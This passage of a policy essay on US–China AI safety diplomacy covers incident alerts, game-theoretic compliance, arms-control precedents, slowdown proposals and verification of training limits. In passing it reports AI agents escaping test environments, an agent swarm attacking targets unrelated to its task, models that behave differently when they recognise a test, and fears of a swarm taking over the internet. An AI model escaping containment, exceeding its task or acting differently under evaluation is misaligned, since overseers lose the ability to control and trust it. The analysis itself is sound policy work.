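Elmgren and Koh want to keep clearly hostile acts by a state out of the channel. That is reasonable once investigators know who is responsible, but nobody would know in the first hour. Bessent's description has a similar gap. It covers each country's own models, but Washington might not yet be sure that the model was American. Copying the 1971 duty to report unexplained incidents would help. The two governments could also agree in advance that an alert admits no legal responsibility, so that sending one would look a little less like admitting fault.

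### Leaks, false alarms and silence

American security officials may object that China would learn something about American weaknesses from every alert. Limiting what the alerts contain would reduce how much China learns, and some of the information would come out anyway, as when Chinese newspapers had reported the September escape by the 29th. It would be a more serious problem if the United States reported its accidents and China did not. In a voluntary channel, the United States could respond only by sending less information itself.

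False alarms could also make the channel useless. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents allegedly escaped from test environments, EconoTimes reported. If Washington had sent an urgent alert about each one, Chinese officials would soon have stopped paying attention. It would help to separate urgent warnings from routine reports and to make mistaken alerts easy to withdraw. Some false alarms are still worth accepting, because if a government waits until it is certain, its warning will usually come too late.

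The hardest objection to answer is that China has left calls unanswered before. Elmgren and Koh recommend civilian hosts because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. That would probably help, but the unanswered calls of 1999 and 2001 were made on the line between the capitals, not the military one. Regular use is a better safeguard, since ignoring a weekly exchange would take a deliberate decision. No procedure can make Beijing answer if its leaders want to show anger, so the channel would be most dependable for accidents and criminal attacks outside a wider political crisis.

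### Proposals at Brookings

Brookings held discussions of the US–China talks on 6 October and 23 November, the second titled *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). In October, Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed starting with limited exchanges, which he called "selective sharing". According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), the governments could even begin with facts already in the newspapers and postpone detailed rules on what each must disclose.

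The OpenAI escape would suit this approach well. American and Chinese officials could each use the published account to draft the alert they would have wanted, then compare drafts. They would learn where their thresholds differed without revealing any secrets.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped the November round would produce a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that might cross borders. Chan thought both were feasible. Sheehan also wanted specialists to discuss how to build test environments that can contain a model, and how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Such exchanges could prevent some of the accidents that the channel would be used to report.

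James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework for AI. He thought the United States and China saw the risks too differently and lacked the data for such negotiations, and he preferred to discuss standards and guidelines. An incident channel does not need an arms control treaty, and its reports could eventually supply some of the missing data.

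## Whether governments that quarrel in public can keep joint safety commitments

A government that reports an AI accident to a rival helps the rival and embarrasses itself. Most of the commitments that the US and China have discussed would similarly disadvantage the side that keeps them, so each government may be tempted to break them when the other is unlikely to find out. Public hostility could strengthen that temptation. Political scientists studied this problem long before AI, mainly in trade and nuclear weapons.

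### Why leaders make concessions in private

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the American political scientist Robert Putnam compared international bargaining to a game played at two tables. A leader faces foreign negotiators at one table and domestic legislators, officials and companies at the other. Putnam called the deals that could win enough support at home a leader's "win-set". Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

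Public accusations shrink the range of deals that both governments could get accepted at home. American officials who have called Chinese developers thieves will find it harder to defend a deal with Beijing to Congress. But Putnam also showed that foreign talks can help one side of a domestic argument. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, leaders used foreign demands to push through policies that some of their own officials already wanted. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who privately favoured government review of new models, could likewise use an agreement with China to push for that review.

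James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) argues that a leader who makes a threat in public and then backs down suffers political damage at home, known as an audience cost. Because this makes bluffing riskier, a public threat is more believable than a private one. The same reasoning applies to promises only if the audience wants them kept, and American voters who distrust China might applaud a president for breaking one.

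Secrecy therefore makes it easier both to make concessions and to break promises. In a closed meeting, a negotiator can make concessions without critics at home hearing of them, but nobody at home will then complain if the government breaks its promise. If Xi did accept human involvement in military decisions when he was in Shenzhen, as Bessent says, he would face few consequences for ignoring that commitment, because the Chinese public has never heard of it. Either government would find it more awkward to abandon the incident channel, because both have announced it.

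Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that states that want only to be safe still end up threatening each other because the steps one state takes to protect itself often make its neighbours less safe. The problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software can help to repair them or to exploit them, and a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is used to design medicines or cyberweapons.

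### A worked example

Jervis thought states would cooperate more readily if they could see what other states were doing.

In a simple repeated game, two governments decide each year whether to keep a commitment. If both keep it, each gets 3 points. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1. Each government values a point next year at 0.9 of a point this year. If either catches the other cheating, cooperation ends for good.

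Keeping the commitment forever is worth 3 + 3(0.9) + 3(0.9)² + … = 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points. After a breakdown, each government gets 1 point a year, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points.

Let *p* be the chance of catching a cheat in any one year, and *V* the value of cheating every year until caught. The cheat gets 5 now. Next year it either starts again undetected or enters the breakdown:

*V* = 5 + 0.9[(1 − *p*)*V* + 10*p*], so *V* = (5 + 9*p*)/(0.1 + 0.9*p*)

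Keeping the commitment pays if 30 is at least as large as *V*:

30(0.1 + 0.9*p*) ≥ 5 + 9*p*
3 + 27*p* ≥ 5 + 9*p*
*p* ≥ 1/9

Suppose public hostility now makes compliance cost 1 point more, perhaps because newspapers attack any leader who helps the rival. Each government gets 2 points for mutual compliance instead of 3, worth 20 in the long run. The cheat avoids the extra cost, so *V* does not change:

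20(0.1 + 0.9*p*) ≥ 5 + 9*p*
2 + 18*p* ≥ 5 + 9*p*
*p* ≥ 1/3

In the friendlier case, cheating would not be worthwhile even if a cheater could expect to go undetected for nine years. In the hostile case, the two governments would have to catch a cheater within about three years to deter cheating. The table shows the same example under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of detection needed each year |
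|---|---|
| The original example | 11% |
| Being caught also costs the leader 10 points at home | 7% |
| False alarms end honest cooperation in 5% of years | 21% |
| Hostility makes compliance cost 1 point more | 33% |
| Governments value next year at 0.7 of this year, not 0.9 | 43% |
| Hostility, and next year valued at 0.7 | Cheating pays even if detection is certain |

The last two rows matter for a president who will leave office in January 2029 and may care little about what happens to an agreement afterwards. In this example, short time horizons and hostility together do far more damage than either does alone.

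The example's numbers are invented, and real governments do not know each other's payoffs. The example also treats each country as a single player, although a company could break a commitment without its government's knowledge. Its most doubtful assumption for AI is that every year is like the last. If one year of secret work could produce a decisive lead, the threat of ending cooperation afterwards would not deter cheating. But some safety measures are worth taking whatever the rival does, and these need no inspectors because a government gains nothing by cheating on them.

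### Arms control between Washington and Moscow

In May 1972 President Richard Nixon signed two agreements in Moscow, one limiting missile defences and the other freezing the number of long-range missile launchers. Less than three weeks earlier he had announced the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Both governments benefited from settling much of the substance in private, through Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and from publishing the texts once they had agreed.

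Each government could also check the other's compliance by using satellites to count missile silos, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites. The Biological Weapons Convention, which both signed in the same year, provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union went on to build a huge secret biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. At a friendly moment in the Cold War, the Soviet government broadly respected the limits its rival could check while massively violating the ban its rival had no way to check. Other differences may have contributed, but this is about as fair a test of the theory as history provides.

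Hostility interrupted US–Soviet arms talks. President Jimmy Carter shelved a second treaty on long-range weapons after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, although both governments broadly kept to its limits for several years. In November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on medium-range missiles as new American missiles arrived in Europe. Negotiations resumed in 1985, and the resulting 1987 treaty let inspectors visit missile bases.

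Governments also punished cheating less severely than the example assumes. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the treaty on missile defences. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989, and the treaty stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

An AI agreement would be harder to enforce than a nuclear arms treaty because missile silos take a long time to build and stay in place, while a thief can copy a model's parameters onto a few disks.

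### When China suspends talks

After Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled three kinds of military meeting and suspended cooperation in five other areas. The five included climate change and illegal drugs, on which China had its own reasons to cooperate. Climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November, but military contacts resumed only after the two met at Woodside a year later.

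In July 2024, China suspended its arms control and non-proliferation talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, only eight months after the first round. But Chinese diplomats continued to negotiate about nuclear risk through another channel, and in Lima that November, Xi endorsed human control of nuclear weapons.

Both suspensions were about Taiwan. The 2026 disputes over chips and copied models did not lead to a suspension, even at their loudest. On 14 September China's foreign ministry criticised American "fearmongering" about AI, and its commerce ministry dismissed the distillation accusations as groundless and accused Washington of seeking an AI "monopoly", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The AI dialogue opened six days later, under a trade mechanism that the same commerce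 ministry runs.

This is good evidence that Beijing treats technology disputes as a normal part of the relationship, but weaker evidence that a safety commitment would last. The dialogue has so far required little of either government, and nobody has confirmed that it met again in November. It has also not yet been tested by a crisis over Taiwan. China gave up cooperation on drugs and climate change during the 2022 crisis, and it might well give up an exchange on model testing in another.

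### The calls for a slowdown

The heads of the leading American AI companies asked for something much more demanding on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" (translated from 华尔街见闻, *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁*, 2026), and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed.

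Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which made progress faster and harder to control. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents worked as a group and attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two would let researchers greatly reduce the danger.

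He proposed three steps:

- each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can report incidents and check its promises
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei had written a second essay by early December with five principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

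More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already made a similar request in July, when they called on the US government to prepare for slowing automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. Each laboratory could in theory have slowed down alone, but Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that competition had driven much of the progress, so the executives' proposals depended on joint action and to some extent on regulation. The companies faced much the same problem as the two governments in the example.

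Neither president supported them. Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Altman had suggested that the two leaders could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, but this evidently did not persuade Trump.

#### China's objections

The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China, ABC7 Los Angeles reported. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and he wanted to keep restricting chip sales. He also promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". The Chinese complaint is therefore a fair reading of the essay, since the leading country would stay ahead if both advanced at the same limited speed.

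In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) accept that Beijing will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently second. They want Washington to encourage a mutual deal with "the threat of throttling", meaning holding China back. A threat might get Beijing to negotiate, but it would also make compliance look like surrender, the kind of added burden that raised the threshold in the example. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked, from Beijing's point of view, if Washington wants help with the safety of advanced AI while restricting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

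Other critics questioned the executives' motives. A professor at the University of Hong Kong, quoted by Forlini, called Amodei's essay "self-serving editorializing" by a company whose lead was shrinking. Scholars at Fudan University had made a fuller case in June, after Anthropic first said it would favour a pause. Its condition, according to Fortune (2026), was that several leading laboratories in several countries stop on the same terms. The scholars noted in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public three days before the proposal, when a reputation for safety would help it with investors.

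The timing suggests a commercial motive, but a company can profit from a true warning. In September, Altman said that OpenAI might delay its own share sale because of the safety situation, which is hard to explain as salesmanship.

The Fudan University scholars' practical objections are stronger. They argued that no independent body could confirm that a laboratory had stopped, that companies can train models secretly in private data centres, and that thousands of smaller developers would remain outside any agreement. Anthropic had cited the 1987 missile treaty as a precedent, but the scholars replied that missiles changed slowly, while several generations of AI models might appear before diplomats finished an agreement. They also cited a report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations. Beijing could reasonably ask whether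 a pause would apply to that work.

Before the presidents met on 24 September, Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that any agreement was "a long way" off. The two governments had not even settled which models to test or what role the state should play, and the meeting produced no agreement.

### Four commitments and how to check them

Baker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that rival states may cooperate against a grave threat only if each can verify that the other complies. How much verification they need depends on what a state would gain by cheating.

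#### Human control of nuclear use

No arrangement exists to verify the Lima principle fully, and none is likely. An inspector would have to examine the computers and procedures a rival uses to launch its nuclear weapons, and neither country would allow this because it would show the other how to disable them. A demonstration would prove little, since engineers could change the software the next day.

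The principle that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons may be easy to keep, because leaders have strong reasons of their own to retain that decision. A president who secretly handed it to a program would gain very little in ordinary times. The temptation would grow if a government feared that a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they could respond. In the 1980s, that fear led the Soviet Union to build a partly automatic retaliation system, although officers in a bunker reportedly still had to make the final decision.

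Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He would extend the Lima principle to Britain, France and Russia, and he wants Washington and Beijing to agree on more detailed "red lines". The two governments could at least tell each other which tasks they never give to software. Neither could verify what the other said, but planners would know better what to ask about in a crisis.

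#### Incident notification

A duty to report accidents needs a way to discover the ones a government does not report. If an escaped agent breaks into foreign computers, the victims may find traces of it. If the agent stays on its laboratory's network, the other country will probably learn of it only from a leak, a spy or the company itself.

Detection would therefore be less reliable in China than in the United States. American companies have published accounts of several escapes, and American journalists, courts and state regulators can expose others. Chinese companies face less of this pressure. The US government would know that the Chinese government could keep quiet about an accident with less risk of exposure than it could itself.

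Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, whose job would include reporting incidents. This could make American reports more believable, and similar evaluators in Chinese laboratories could do the same for Chinese reports. They would not have to be Americans, but they would need enough independence to contradict the company they evaluate. Neither government has announced a way to check the other's reports.

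#### Shared testing methods

Testing is the easiest of the four to check, because scientists can repeat each other's work. If Chinese and American teams test the same open-weight model under the same conditions and get very different results, one team has made a mistake or left something out of its description of the test. The two countries could run these comparisons now, without inspectors or new hardware.

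Repeating a test would not reveal whether a government had kept its best tests to itself, or whether companies use the agreed methods on unreleased models. Checking the companies' methods would require access to their laboratories, which no arrangement between the two governments provides. But a government gains only a little by withholding a test, and the other still benefits from the tests it receives, so an exchange could continue despite considerable mistrust.

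#### Limits on training

Of the possible commitments, a limit on training would reward cheating most and need the strictest verification. Most proposals limit the number of calculations a developer may use to train one model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks for inspectors: preventing violations at monitored data centres, making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden.

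New chips are fairly easy to track, because one Taiwanese company makes almost all the advanced ones and a single Dutch company makes the machines it needs. Inspectors could install cameras in a declared data centre, measure its power supply and rerun samples of the work to check whether the developer had described it honestly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes adding automated checks of training code and data. A developer might invent a better method on a small secret cluster, but would still need the large monitored one to make full use of it, and checks of the code there might then reveal the method.

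Finding hidden chips is much harder. A site with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit, draws about 10 megawatts and has unusually large cooling equipment for its size. In the study Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a computer program using satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all the smaller ones. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a shipping container that looks ordinary from the outside. If a government deliberately disguised its data centres, the researchers could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips would remain unaccounted for.

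The compared proposals would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. Running at about 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ calculations in a month. They would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷, though a hidden site ten times as large could do it in roughly ten months. Satellites and inspections might therefore be enough to enforce a generous limit, but they would not be enough for a strict one. Better algorithms will make enforcement harder, because developers will need fewer calculations to produce the same dangerous ability.

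Developers could also spread a training run over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends registering chips and checking their location. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded question and times the answer. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. The method would not catch old, unregistered chips that a developer added to a network of registered ones.

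Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think that within about a year governments could start to check where AI chips are, who uses them and for what. They designed the checks to enforce American export controls but suggest the same methods could help monitor international agreements.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Leading manufacturers would need 18 months to four years to develop a meter inside each chip that counts its calculations, and the meters would take another four years to become common. That is at least five and a half years, while Amodei was worried about the next 12 months. Software can already recognise AI training from a data centre's activity with 95% accuracy, but only where the operator cooperates.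 Nobody has properly tested it against an operator who is trying to disguise the work.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), where they argue that physical inspections can often substitute for the missing technology if governments have enough political will. Inspections could begin before new chips are ready, but each government would have to let inspectors from a rival or a neutral body into its most valuable laboratories.

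Export controls create a further difficulty. If a Chinese company declared all its chips to inspectors, including smuggled ones, American officials could use the list to trace and punish the suppliers. Beijing would probably refuse a full register unless Washington promised not to use it for that purpose. Congress would dislike that promise, since it would amount to an amnesty for smugglers. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse such legal and political obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other.

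### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain has offered a wider forum for some of these commitments. In 2027 it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that the prime minister wanted to negotiate a global AI agreement and presented Britain as an honest broker.

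On 30 November Burnham named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would rest on four "guardrails":

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
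- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of criminals and other bad actors

The British AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

The first guardrail should be easy for Washington and Beijing to endorse, since both already speak of human control. The third would help more with verification, because a neutral expert can see things that neither government would show the other. China might still hesitate to treat Britain as neutral, because Britain is a close American ally and its institute works closely with American companies.

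The United States may be the bigger obstacle. Less than two weeks before Burnham's announcement, Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. He might accept a voluntary text, as his administration did in New Delhi. But the G20 works by consensus, so its members would probably weaken the guardrails until both the United States and China could sign. The compact would then resemble the Bletchley Declaration, unless the new standards specified something definite to test.

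### The argument over talking at all

Some former American officials think the talks are worthwhile even if they produce no commitments. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, values them for "visibility into where China is going" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She argued that if Americans stopped talking, they would no longer have the chance to understand China's weakness, "much less how to exploit it".

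Chu is right that officials learn things from regular contact that they cannot learn from satellites, such as which risks worry their counterparts and who has the authority to act. But a Chinese official who read her remarks would be foolish to send an engineer who speaks candidly. If both delegations treat the talks as intelligence gathering, they will give guarded answers, and the information will be less useful.

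American sceptics fear the same leakage in the other direction, as Melanie Hart complained about earlier meetings. The danger is real for unreleased models but much smaller for tests of open-weight models, which both countries can already download, so those tests are a safer place to start.

Sceptics also worry that Beijing could keep the talks going so that Washington postpones new restrictions for fear of upsetting them. The record of 2026 is mixed. The new rules on rented chips came out just before the Shenzhen meeting, but by Trump's own account officials may have held back over Megaspeed to avoid a quarrel with China. Setting a date for each restriction, independent of the diplomatic calendar, would reduce the risk.

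Chinese scholars who support the talks want to keep them narrow. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, she prefers exchanges on testing, a channel for incidents, and joint or separate exercises that simulate an AI emergency. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants cooperation to be reciprocal, limited to serious dangers and open to developing countries. Her list of dangers includes cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control and attacks on critical infrastructure.

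A limited scope fits the theory well, since a government can more easily keep a promise that requires little of it, and its rival can more easily check a precise one. Reciprocity will be harder to arrange, because American testers can download most of the best Chinese models and examine them without permission, while Chinese testers cannot do the same with the leading American ones. If Beijing insists on equal access, Washington would have to ask Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to open their models to Chinese experts, or offer something else in return.
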